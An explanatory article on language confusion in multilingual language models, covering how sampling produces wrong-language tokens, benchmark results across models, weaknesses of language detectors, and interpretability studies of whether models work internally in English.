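# Language leakage in multilingual AI models: how words and content from one language surface in another, and what this does to safety tests

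## What language leakage is and how a model chooses its next word

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text in many languages and can write in dozens of them, but they sometimes write in the wrong one. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at the company Cohere, reports two examples. When asked for a primary-school text in Korean about good behaviour online, Cohere's model Command R replied in simple Korean but put the English word "would" in the middle of a sentence about visiting safe websites. Llama 3, a model from Meta, received a Japanese request for an article on the effects of rowing exercise and replied in English from the title on.

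Cross-lingual leakage occurs when words or content from one language appear, unrequested, in text written in another. Its visible form is language confusion, in which a model responds in a language that nobody requested and the context does not call for. A user can request a language implicitly, by asking a question in Hindi, or explicitly, by ending an English prompt with "Reply in Turkish". Models fail in both situations.

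Researchers use different names for the problem. Marchisio and colleagues call it "language confusion", as do Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Language Confusion Gate*. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a study centred on Alibaba's Qwen models, uses the term "unexpected code-switching", and other writers use "language mixing". "Token leakage" is not an established research term.

Code-switching is the deliberate, meaningful mixing of languages by bilingual people, and it is not an error. According to Ace Linguist's blog post *Code-Switching for Robots* (2026), people choose each language for a reason, whereas the stray words in a chatbot's reply are usually an unwanted artifact. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example of human code-switching: "What is the reason for doing a 워밍업 세트 before the main 운동?" The Korean words mean "warm-up set" and "exercise". The Korean nouns sit within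 English grammar, which makes English what linguists call the matrix language. Bilingual speakers also switch between sentences and even within a word.

Sometimes a model is right to mix languages. Zhang and colleagues list cases where a reply needs two languages: an Arabic answer that contains a Python program, Chinese text that uses a technical term such as ReLU, and an English explanation of a Chinese poem. Foreign letters in a reply are therefore weak evidence of a fault until someone has checked what the user wanted.

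Machine translation systems had this fault before chatbots did. Researchers called it off-target translation, in which a system translates into the wrong language. According to Marchisio and colleagues, it typically occurred when multilingual systems built around English translated between two languages that had never been paired in training. In a related error, called source-language hallucination, systems that had learned a task from English examples wrote in English when they should have used another language. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (Shafique and Marchisio, 2026) groups both errors with the language confusion of current models. Unlike a translation system, which always has a source text whose language can carry over into the output, a chatbot has no source language as such. The Korean prompt that led to "would", for example, contained no English to copy.

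### How a model writes one token

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. OpenAI counts the ten characters of "Cómo estás" as five tokens, according to El País' *Alerta por fallos recurrentes en ChatGPT*. Developers fix the vocabulary of tokens before training, and use one vocabulary for all languages. Zhang and colleagues sorted the 151,936 tokens of Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, by script and found 94,666 in Latin script, 27,658 in Chinese or Japanese and 10,355 symbols. The remaining 19,257 cover every other script, including Arabic, Korean and Russian. The model chooses each token from this whole vocabulary, whatever the language of the conversation.

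Many tokens are smaller than a word, so a model can switch languages partway through a word. Marchisio and colleagues give an example from a Spanish reply about the parts of a news story, where the model wrote "epígraf瓦解" instead of "epígrafes" (captions). It began the Spanish word and finished with the Chinese word for "collapse".

To produce the next token, the model first turns every token of the text so far into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates them with information from the surrounding text. The list that represents the text so far at a given layer is called the hidden state. After the last layer, the model takes a stored list for each token in the vocabulary, multiplies it entry by entry with the hidden state, and adds up the products. The sum is that token's logit, its raw score as the next token.

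A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is a setting called the temperature, the probability of token i is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. A low temperature widens the differences between the candidates and a high one evens them out.

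An invented example with only two candidate tokens shows how temperature affects the chance of drawing a word in the wrong language. Suppose the token in the right language has a logit of 5 and the token in the wrong language has a logit of 2. For the wrong-language token, the formula simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(3 / T)), where T is the temperature. Temperature is set outside the model, so changing it leaves these logits the same. The software draws the wrong-language token about 0.25% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, about 4.7% at 1 and about 11.9% at 1.5.

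Lowering the temperature helps in this example because the right-language token has the higher logit. If the two logits were swapped, lowering the temperature from 1.5 to 0.5 would raise the probability of choosing the wrong-language token from 88.1% to 99.75%. Greedy decoding, which always chooses the token with the highest logit, would then produce the error every time.

Most systems also shorten the list of candidates before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software then rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens so that they sum to 1. In the two-token case with p at 0.9, the right-language token has 95.3% of the probability at a temperature of 1, so it is the only token kept and the other cannot appear. At a temperature of 1.5 it has only 88.1%, which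 is below p, so the wrong-language token is kept too and can be drawn.

Marchisio and colleagues give a larger toy example, in which the text so far is "the quick brown". The candidates are "fox", "dog", "cube", 狐狸 (Chinese for "fox") and "after", with logits of 0.75, 0.20, −0.10, −0.20 and −0.30. With p at 0.75 and the temperature at 1, the first four stay in the set, and the Chinese word has a 16% chance of being chosen. Raising the temperature to 2 increases that chance to just over 20%. At a temperature of 0.5, the combined probability of the three English words ahead of it already reaches p, so the Chinese word drops out. Cutting p to 0.7 with the temperature at 1 also removes it.

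A confusion point is a step at which the model could sample a token from another language. Marchisio and colleagues coined the term for the place where a wrong-language word appears, and Zhang and colleagues extended it to any step where one could appear.

Small chances add up over a long reply. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a wrong-language token, independently of the others, a 500-token reply would contain at least one about 5% of the time. But the steps are not independent, because the model computes each new token from the text so far, including any stray English word it has already produced. This may be one reason why some slips last a word and others continue for longer.

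### What sets the language

The same logits determine the reply's language, meaning and grammar, and those logits depend on everything in the context. Nothing in this sequence sets the language separately.

Oh and colleagues saw the effect of context when they gave five models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, English questions containing Korean noun phrases. Native speakers had confirmed that such questions call for an English answer. The larger the share of Korean letters in the prompt, the more often the models answered in Korean. They also tended to answer in the language of the prompt's last word, regardless of its role in the sentence, while the first word had no comparable influence. These are correlations, so they don't show how the models choose a language. An explicit instruction, which is also part of the context, had a much stronger effect than the share of Korean letters.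 When the prompt named the reply language, nearly all replies were in that language.

A model has no language switch, but it can have internal signals that are associated with a language and vary in strength. *Qwen-Scope* describes a signal for Chinese that grows over the tokens just before an unwanted change to Chinese.

The logits are a product of training, which usually has several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning trains it further on example prompts paired with the desired responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the kinds that score well more likely.

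Each stage of training allows some leakage. Pretraining text contains translations and foreign words, so Marchisio and colleagues expect a newly pretrained model to switch languages at times, and later training to reinforce the desired behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning does this only indirectly. *Qwen-Scope* points out that it pushes the model towards the target response but gives no explicit signal against an unwanted switch. Reinforcement learning could give one, but only if the model happens to make such a switch during training. *Qwen-Scope* makes this argument about endless repetition, another rare fault, but it applies equally to a foreign word that appears once in several hundred replies.

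### Kinds of leakage

Leakage can affect a single word, such as "would", a passage, or a whole reply, such as the English one about rowing. Marchisio and colleagues describe a passage-length case in which Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, received a question in Chinese about the everyday uses of oil. It began its answer in Chinese, listing several ways of frying and grilling, then switched to German mid-sentence. It continued the same answer in German, explaining that oil also serves as a salad dressing.

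Where a model switches languages matters as well as how much it switches. A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that comes before the final answer, and the trace can be in one language and the answer in another. Shafique and Marchisio therefore calculate language consistency, the share of outputs in the requested language, separately for traces and answers. Many products show users only the answer or a summary of the trace, so users don't see a switch in the trace. Such a switch isn't necessarily harmful. Ace Linguist notes that forcing a model to reason in a language other than English can make its results worse.

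Content can also leak between languages without any foreign words appearing. Developers might train a model to withhold a fact in English, then find that it still gives the fact to anyone who asks in Chinese. The reply would be in ordinary Chinese, so a language detector would not flag it. Models represent some concepts with the same internal patterns in different languages, called shared representations, but this sharing is only partial. Training in one language therefore may or may not change what a model does in another.

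A tester can observe the extent, place and content of a leak, but these don't establish its cause. In August 2025, for instance, Thai and Chinese characters appeared in some of Claude's replies to English prompts. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes this to a server misconfiguration that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear. A user who saw one of these replies could not have told whether it came from this fault or from a correctly working system that happened to pick an unlikely token.

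Language leakage matters for safety testing because testers often judge a model by whether it refuses harmful requests in a given language. A garbled or wrong-language reply may be neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. If the scoring counts every such reply as safe, the model may get its highest safety scores in the languages it handles poorly.

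## How often models answer in the wrong language: the Language Confusion Benchmark and its successors

Systematic measurement of language confusion began in 2024, when Marchisio and colleagues released the Language Confusion Benchmark. It contains 7,100 prompts covering 15 languages, including English, French, German, Arabic, Hindi, Korean and Vietnamese. In the 2,600 monolingual prompts, a user writes in one language and implicitly expects an answer in the same language. The 4,500 cross-lingual prompts are in English and ask for a reply in one of the other 14 languages. Most prompts come from public collections, including real ChatGPT conversations. Annotators wrote the rest, including a set of complex English prompts with a median length of 159 words. The benchmark excludes prompts that call for a single word, a list, code or a formula, because language detectors do poorly on such text.

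Scoring has two steps. First, a language identification program called fastText checks each line of a reply. The line-level pass rate (LPR) is the share of replies in which every line is in the right language:

LPR = replies with no wrong-language line / all replies

The second step looks for isolated foreign words, and covers only the replies that passed the first. It gives the word-level pass rate (WPR):

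WPR = replies with no wrong-language line and no stray word / replies with no wrong-language line

The definition of a stray word depends on the script. In Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Russian replies, the software searches for English words from a dictionary list. In replies in languages that use the Latin alphabet, it searches for characters from other scripts. A Korean reply containing the English word "would" therefore fails, but a German reply containing it passes as long as fastText still labels the line as German.

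The word-level rate can mislead on its own. Marchisio and colleagues imagine a model that answers 100 Arabic prompts with one reply in Arabic and 99 in English. Only the Arabic reply is left to check for word-level errors, so the rate would be 100% if that reply contained no English words. They therefore also report the harmonic mean of the two rates, which here would be 2%.

### Scores in 2024

The team limited replies to 100 tokens and used a low temperature of 0.3. These are some of the average line-level pass rates:

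| Model | Monolingual prompts | Cross-lingual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Command R+ (August 2024 version) | 99.3% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 92.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0% | 81.4% |
| Command R (original version) | 98.6% | 68.1% |
| Mistral Large | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0% | 30.3% |

Llama 3 tended to reply in English. None of its responses to Korean prompts passed, and only 31% of its responses to German prompts did, although German is a high-resource language. Llama 3.1 almost never had this problem on monolingual prompts. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the benchmark, for instance in *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026).

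Training on mostly English examples made confusion worse. Marchisio and colleagues compared pretrained models with versions tuned to follow instructions. Across six languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, Llama 3's average line-level pass rate fell from 94.7% before tuning to 12.1% after, while Command R's rose from 85.9% to 99.6%.

The team tuned the pretrained Command R to test the effect of the tuning data directly. English-only supervised fine-tuning lowered its monolingual line-level pass rate from 86.2% to 77.8%, while fine-tuning on a mixture that was still 90% English raised it to 98.3%. But the word-level pass rate fell from 98.7% to 95.5% with the multilingual mixture, and to 93.4% after a further stage of multilingual training on preferred and rejected responses. Evidently, training that keeps a model in the right language overall can also make it more likely to slip in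 single words from another language.

Complex prompts also caused more failures. GPT-4o passed on about 97% of the simpler cross-lingual prompts and 82.1% of the complex ones, while the original Command R passed on 39.0% of the complex ones. Grouping the prompts by length showed no clear pattern, so length didn't seem to be the reason. The position of the language instruction mattered more. Command R passed about 85% of the time when the instruction stood alone at the start or end of the prompt, but 69% when it was part of the request, as in "Write an essay in Korean".

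Raising the temperature mainly affected single words. Command R's monolingual word-level pass rate fell from 97.2% at temperature 0 to 86.5% at temperature 1, and to about 75% in Japanese and Chinese.

### Measuring how mixed the output is

A pass rate records whether a reply failed, but not how badly. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Easily Confused*, proposed a measure called Language Confusion Entropy, which also reflects how many languages appear and in what proportions. They identify the language of every line or word and calculate each language's share of the output, p. The entropy is then

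H = − Σ₁ (1 − p) log p − Σ₂ p log p

where the first sum runs over the expected languages and the second over the unexpected ones.

Suppose a user expects German, but only 90% of the lines are German and the other 10% are English. With natural logarithms, H is 0.24. If five languages share that 10% equally, H rises to 0.40, although a pass rate would treat both outputs the same. The first sum grows quickly as the expected language's share falls, so output that is 1% German and 99% English scores 4.57.

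Chen and colleagues applied the measure to replies from eight models in the 2024 benchmark. Higher line-level entropy was strongly associated with a lower line-level pass rate, with a rank correlation of −0.83. The word-level correlation was weaker, at −0.5, partly because the benchmark checks only for English words in replies in languages with non-Latin scripts.

The measure has a weakness on cross-lingual prompts because Chen and colleagues count both the requested language and the language of the prompt as expected. If an English prompt asks for Turkish, a response that is 90% Turkish and 10% English gets the same score as one with those proportions reversed.

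### Stray characters in newer models

In October 2025 Zhang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, had 14 newer models translate English text into Arabic, Chinese, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. They kept only texts whose reference translation contains no Latin letters, and counted the replies with at least one character from an unwanted script. They did not use the Language Confusion Benchmark because some of its prompts call for foreign terms and its detector sometimes makes mistakes.

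| Model | Replies with stray Chinese or Japanese characters | Replies with stray Latin characters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | 0.14% | 0.57% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.67% | 1.06% |
| Grok 4 | 0.18% | 1.21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.27% | 5.07% |

Small differences in this table mean little. The published percentages are all consistent with a sample of about 2,820 replies per model, which would make Gemini's 0.04% a single reply. A model that produced no stray Chinese or Japanese characters in a sample that size could still have a true rate of up to about 0.1%, so the test can't distinguish Claude from Gemini on this measure. Qwen3-235B's 5.07%, by contrast, would be about 143 replies. The two DeepSeek rows show that a newer version can do worse than an older one.

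Translation may itself encourage some of these errors. On Zhang and colleagues' conference poster, Claude Sonnet 4 leaves the English word "with" in a Hebrew sentence, and GPT-5-Chat leaves the Chinese word 加工 ("processing") in a Thai one. Both words appear in the source text. In a third example, Qwen3-235B used the Chinese character 北 ("north") in the Korean for "North Atlantic", but it was translating from English, so the character did not come from the source text.

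### Prompts that contain two languages

Bilingual users often mix languages in a prompt. Oh, Yoo and Oh's 2025 paper *Evaluating LLMs' Language Confusion in Code-switching Context* tested leading models on prompts that mixed English and Korean, and found that even the best often replied in the wrong language. Their larger follow-up, OLA, shows that the errors run mostly in one direction. When a question had Korean grammar and some English nouns, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro always replied in Korean, as native speakers expected. When it had English grammar and Korean nouns, each model replied in English in only 20% to 24% of cases.

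GPT-5.1 did even worse on English questions with Chinese nouns, replying in English to only 8.8% of them. With Indonesian nouns, it replied in English to 16.9%. Indonesian uses the Latin alphabet, so a change of script can't fully explain these low rates.

Oh and colleagues also looked for characters from unrelated languages, such as Russian or Japanese, in replies to the Korean questions. These characters appeared in 0.24% of replies from the pretrained version of OLMo, an open model, and in 10.25% from the fully trained version. This agrees with the finding on Command R that further training can increase single-word slips.

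A single irrelevant sentence can also change the language of a reply. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) placed a Hindi sentence before each of 500 English trivia questions. They used it to tell the model that the sentence was unrelated to the question and should be ignored. Llama-3.1-8B used Hindi script in 58% of its replies, while four other small models did so in at most 1.2%.

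This switch distorted the accuracy score because the scoring software looked for an exact match with the English answer. Llama answered 148 questions correctly without the Hindi sentence but switched to Hindi script when it was present. Marwah and colleagues read the 148 Hindi-script replies and found that 120 were correct. Counting such answers as correct lowered the model's error rate from 71% to 47%, close to the 42% it had without the Hindi sentence.

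### Models working as agents

*BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The test has 699 tasks, each in 23 languages. A Gemini model judged all the text a user would see, and a run failed if any passage was in the wrong language.

Language consistency was lower in low-resource languages for all five models. GPT-5.6-Terra was consistent in 98.8% of runs in high-resource languages and 89.6% in low-resource ones. The figures were 90.4% and 86.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, and 94.5% and 81.7% for Qwen 3.8 Max. The high-resource group includes English, where drifting into English can't count as an error, so part of the gap may come from how the languages were grouped.

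The type of task made a larger difference. Claude Opus 4.8 was consistent in 98.5% of runs on service tasks such as food delivery, but in only 61.8% on travel and shopping plans. In a sample of 2,000 inconsistent runs from the planning tasks and another group of tasks, Kuang and colleagues found that 91.2% of the switches were into English. Many switches were short announcements. In 13 of 20 planning runs they read by hand, the agent introduced its plan with an English phrase such as "Let me compile a travel plan now". The 38.2% of planning runs counted as inconsistent therefore did not necessarily produce plans in English.

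The drift towards English is the opposite of what Oh and colleagues found with mixed questions, where models avoided English too often. So a tester can't assume that a model will always err in the same direction.

### What the detectors miss

All these rates depend on software that identifies which language a text is in, and it is less reliable on short text. *Are you speaking my languages?* (2026) gives the example of "ja", a word in more than ten languages. To avoid this problem, Marchisio and colleagues ran fastText only on sequences of more than four words, so their line-level check can miss a very short line in the wrong language.

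Closely related languages are hard to tell apart even in full sentences. *CHALIS* (Tichý and Libovický, 2026) collects sentences that are correct in two languages, such as "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem"), which is both Czech and Slovak. The detector OpenLID labelled 91% of the shared Czech and Slovak sentences as Czech, while another detector, fastText, labelled 62% as Slovak. A model that replied in perfect Czech could therefore fail a test because of which detector the tester chose.

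A similar problem may have affected the 2024 benchmark. The Command and GPT models scored close to 100% in most languages on monolingual prompts, but only 92% to 97% in Indonesian. Indonesian is very similar to Malay, and fastText may have confused the two.

Detectors also rely heavily on script. When Tichý and Libovický rewrote Russian, Bulgarian and other Cyrillic text in Latin letters, fastText and two other detectors failed to identify the language at all.

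Counting characters by script avoids the need to identify a language, but it can't detect a Spanish word in an English sentence, because both languages use Latin script. This is a large gap, since 22 of the European Union's 24 official languages also use it. The Qwen team's test has the same limitation, so its rates cover only leakage that changes the script.

Simple rules also flag legitimate foreign words, such as names and technical terms. Marchisio and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving capitalised words, which are often names or acronyms, out of their English word list. Zhang and colleagues reduced it by choosing texts whose reference translations have no Latin letters. But a model might reasonably keep a name in Latin letters where the human translator had transliterated it, so some of the Latin characters in their table may not be errors.

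Tools that label the language of each word are improving. *MixLID* (Hong, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that three older tools labelled between 23% and 75% of tokens correctly in mixed Spanish and English text, while its own tool labelled 96% correctly. That is accurate enough to describe clearly mixed text, but not to find rare slips. If the tool mislabelled only 0.4% of words in ordinary text, a tenth of its error rate on mixed text, it would still raise about four false alarms in every 1,000 words, which a person would have to check.

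### How reply length affects the rate

Most of these tests report the share of replies with an error, which rises with length because small chances add up. If r is the chance that any one token is a stray one, independently of the others, the probability of at least one in a reply of n tokens is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

A hypothetical model that produces one stray token per 100,000 would have at least one in about 0.1% of its 100-token replies, 2% of its 2,000-token replies and 18% of its 20,000-token replies. The 2024 benchmark stops replies at 100 tokens, so a tester who ran all 2,600 monolingual prompts would expect to see only two or three affected replies. Someone who used the same model to write long reports would see the fault far more often.

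The 100-token limit also affects comparisons between models. Models divide text into tokens differently, so 100 tokens can be a longer passage for one model than for another. A model that tends to stop early has fewer chances to use the wrong language.

Reporting errors per word reduces the effect of length, but the measures' names can be confusing. *TLPO* (2026) uses "word pass rate" for the share of all words that are free of foreign characters, whereas Marchisio and colleagues use it for a share of replies. If replies are 100 words long and errors are independent, a model that scores 99.9% on the first measure could score only about 90% on the second.

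Short tests can't reliably predict the rate in long replies either, so testers have to generate long replies and measure it directly. In the Qwen team's test, 0.57% of GPT-5-Chat's translations contained stray Chinese or Japanese characters. If those translations averaged 40 tokens, the formula predicts such characters in about 25% of 2,000-token replies. That prediction assumes that slips are as common in ordinary writing as in translation, and that one slip doesn't make another more likely. If slips cluster, fewer replies would contain them.

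## Experiments on the language models use internally

Error rates don't explain why a model that has the right answer would write it in the wrong language. One explanation depends on how models store meaning. A model could learn English and Korean as two separate systems, each with its own facts and skills. Or it could use one representation of meaning for both languages and put it into words late in the computation. Once the second kind of model has represented the idea of a flower, it still has to select "flower", "fleur" or 花, and it could select a word from the wrong language.

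Since 2024, several teams have looked for representations shared between languages in the hidden states of open models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. They agree that much is shared but disagree about whether the shared part is language-neutral or essentially English.

### Reading the middle layers

A model normally computes logits only after its last layer. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does the same calculation with the hidden state from an earlier layer. This works because hidden states have the same length at every layer. It produces a ranking of possible next tokens for each layer.

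Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese. The prompts needed one obvious answer in an unmistakable language, which ruled out tokens such as "an", a word in English, French and German. The team therefore chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and have a single-token English translation.

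In the translation task, the prompt gave four words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth word, such as the French "fleur", for the model to translate. In the completion task, the model had to fill the gap in a Chinese sentence, such as one describing something people give as a gift and find in gardens. In a third task, the model only had to repeat a Chinese word.

The largest version of Llama 2 has 80 layers, and its translations into Chinese went through three phases. In layers 1 to 40, the logit lens found no clear candidate. The probabilities had an entropy of about 14 bits, equivalent to roughly 16,000 equally likely tokens. In layers 41 to 70, the entropy fell to between 1 and 2 bits, equivalent to two to four tokens, and the English word was the most likely ("flower", when the model was translating "fleur"). The Chinese word (花) overtook it only in layers 71 to 80.

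The smaller versions showed the same order in the translation and completion tasks, as did tests in German, French and Russian. But in the repetition task, Chinese rose together with English. Wendler and colleagues suggest this may be because all the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian ones. The detour through English seems to be weaker when the vocabulary has a token for the whole word.

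The team concluded that Llama 2 works with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, rather than translating from English as these results might suggest. The logit lens detects only the part of a hidden state that would immediately affect the next token. The alignment between the hidden states and the stored token lists stayed at around 20% until about layer 70, then rose to 30%, so the lens missed much of what the middle layers held.

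An invented example shows how the logit lens could favor an English word for a concept even when the model isn't translating from English. Suppose only two entries in the hidden state matter, one for the idea of a flower and one for Chinese. The stored list for "flower" has 1 and 0 in those places. The list for 花 has 0.8 and 1, because training tied the English word more closely to the idea. If a middle layer has 10 for the idea and 0 for Chinese, the logits are 10 for "flower" and 8 for 花. With no other candidates and a temperature of 1, the lens gives "flower" a probability of 88%. If later layers raise the Chinese entry to 5, the logit of 花 becomes 13 and its probability 95%.

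### Changing the hidden states

The English words in the middle layers could be a by-product with no effect on the reply. To find out, researchers have to change the hidden states and see whether the output changes.

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed that a model processes all its languages, as well as arithmetic, code and images, in one shared space. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that a hub in the brain combines information from sight, hearing and other sources. They first compared the hidden states for 5,260 English sentences with those for their Chinese translations. In all four models they tested, the hidden states for a sentence and its translation were more alike than those for unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers.

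They then tried to change the sentiment of Llama 3's writing. They subtracted the hidden state for "Bad" from the one for "Good" and added the difference, or its reverse, while the model continued 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts. The English words worked about as well as their Spanish or Chinese equivalents and did little damage to the text. In Spanish, the average relevance score was 0.861 without the change and at least 0.857 with it.

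The same technique worked on arithmetic. Given the start of a sum such as "4=1+3", the team used the English words "three" and "two" to make the model write 2 in place of 3. At the best setting, the model wrote 2 and then added "+1" to make the sum correct in more than 90% of cases. This suggests the English words changed the calculation as well as the next symbol.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, changed concept and language separately using activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. In one prompt, they asked the smallest Llama 2 model to translate a word such as "book" from German to Italian, and in a second, to translate another word, such as "lemon", from French to Chinese. They copied the hidden state at the last token of the first prompt into the same layer of the second, one layer at a time, for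 each of 200 pairs of prompts.

| Layer at which the team copied the state | Most likely answer to the second prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

In the middle row (layers 12 to 16), the copied state already contained the instruction to answer in Italian, but the concept of a book had not yet reached that position. Language and concept therefore arrive at different layers, and a researcher can replace one without the other. A model may also determine the reply language well before it turns the concept into a word of that language.

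This left open the possibility that a model stores a German "book" and a Spanish "book" as separate concepts. Dumas and colleagues tested this by averaging hidden states across languages. If the hidden state for a word is the sum of a concept part, c, and a language part, lᵢ, then the average over k languages is

(1/k) Σᵢ (c + lᵢ) = c + (1/k) Σᵢ lᵢ

The team averaged the states for the same concept in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and inserted the result into the French-to-Chinese prompt. This raised the probability of the right Chinese word more than inserting the state from a single language did. The same happened in five other models, including one from the Qwen family. Averaging blurs the language parts together but leaves the concept intact, because the model could not use the average if the two were inseparable.

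These experiments covered only simple concepts, such as "book", that most languages have a word for. The team did not test words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit" (the feeling of being alone in the woods), whose meanings may be harder to separate from their language.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Patching shows that a layer contains certain information, but not how the model uses it. To study how it does, researchers break hidden states down into features, which are patterns of internal activity that each respond to one recognisable thing, such as the idea of smallness or text in French. They usually find features by training a second network to rebuild the model's activity from a large set of patterns, only a few of which can be active at once.

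Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same core features for smallness and for opposites became active in all three languages. They activated a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active in all three prompts.

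The team checked this by replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt. The model then gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of each question. When they replaced the features that track the language, the answer changed language but kept its meaning. The proportion of features shared between languages was also more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, so sharing may increase as models grow.

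English still had an advantage, in that the shared features had stronger direct connections to English output words. French and Chinese words relied more on additional features specific to each language. The evidence comes from a few short prompts, and Anthropic acknowledges that even on these its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

### Models trained mainly on Chinese or Japanese

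If a model's middle layers are closer to English tokens because English dominates its training text, then in a model trained mostly on another language they should be closer to that language's tokens. Wu and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia sentences with Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese. When it processed English, its middle layers were closer to Chinese tokens and only its final layers were closer to English ones, the reverse of what happened when the Llama models processed Chinese.

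The researchers also tested BLOOM, whose training text is more evenly mixed across languages. No language clearly dominated its middle layers, where the logit lens mostly produced symbols with no obvious meaning. Yet BLOOM's hidden states for English sentences and their Chinese translations were still similar. A model can therefore represent meaning similarly across languages even when its middle layers don't resemble English.

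*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) compares Llama with Swallow and LLM-jp, two models with more training in Japanese. Llama's intermediate layers favored English before the model produced a Japanese word. Swallow, which had further pretraining in Japanese, gave Japanese a noticeable probability in its middle layers. In LLM-jp, which was trained on both English and Japanese, English almost disappeared from the middle layers when the model repeated Japanese words or completed Japanese sentences.

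*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) also finds differences among newer reasoning models when it applies the logit lens to the first token of the reasoning trace. Qwen-3 shifted to English at an earlier layer than Swallow and CAT-Thinking. Swallow and CAT-Thinking behaved similarly until the last few layers, where Swallow moved to English tokens and CAT-Thinking to non-English ones. The paper treats these results as suggestive because the logit lens can't establish what causes the difference.

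### Does the model work in English?

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue that models make their main decisions in a space centred on English. They had four models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. For Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, the model trained on the widest range of languages.

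Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first. When Llama wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the words for "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared first in English, but the grammatical words "du" and "le" did not. This pattern fits a model that selects the main ideas in a form close to English and supplies the grammar in the output language. It is harder to reconcile with a model that writes a full English sentence and then translates it.

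The team also bases its argument on steering experiments, in which they added hidden-state differences to make the models write about a given topic. Differences computed from English text worked best, even when the output was in another language. The team reasons that in a language-neutral space, every language should work about equally well. But English might also work better because the models have seen more English and represent its words more precisely. The sentiment experiment by Wu and colleagues gives less support to an English-centred space, since English and the language of the text had similar effects.

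Some of the other evidence fits both readings. The averaging experiment rules out a separate concept for each language, but averaging would also work if the model converted every word into English first. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) finds that hidden states for widely used languages resemble those for English more closely, and suggests that reasoning converges on an English-centred path. But the hidden states would also resemble those for English if all languages, including English, converged on a neutral path.

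The logit lens may exaggerate the role of English. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared it with two other methods on the same hidden states. One was the tuned lens, which first adjusts each layer's hidden state to resemble the final layer's. The other groups hidden states by the language of the input, then checks which group a new state resembles most. On open-ended questions, the logit lens gave English much more weight, while the other two methods favoured the language of the task.

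None of the three methods is neutral. The tuned lens is trained to predict the final output, so it may hide a real intermediate step in English, which is why Wendler and colleagues avoided it. The grouping method learns from the input languages and may favour them. Nobody can observe a model's internal language directly, so Bayazit and colleagues can't say which method is right. Their results weaken claims that rest on the logit lens alone, but the researchers did not test patching or other interventions.

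On balance, the evidence favours a shared space that lies nearer to the main training language. BLOOM represents meaning across languages with no leading language, and Baichuan-2 leans towards Chinese, so English has no special role beyond its share of the training text. For a model trained mostly on English, it makes little practical difference whether the model works in English or in a shared space nearer to English, because either would make an English word a likely alternative to the word in the intended language.

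### Where the language comes in

Some parts of a model specialise in one language. Language-specific neurons, for example, are single units in a layer that are active mainly on text in one language. *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching* (Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev, 2025) reports that earlier studies found these neurons mostly in the first and last layers. This would fit a model that reads words in the first layers, works with concepts shared across languages in the middle and produces words at the end.

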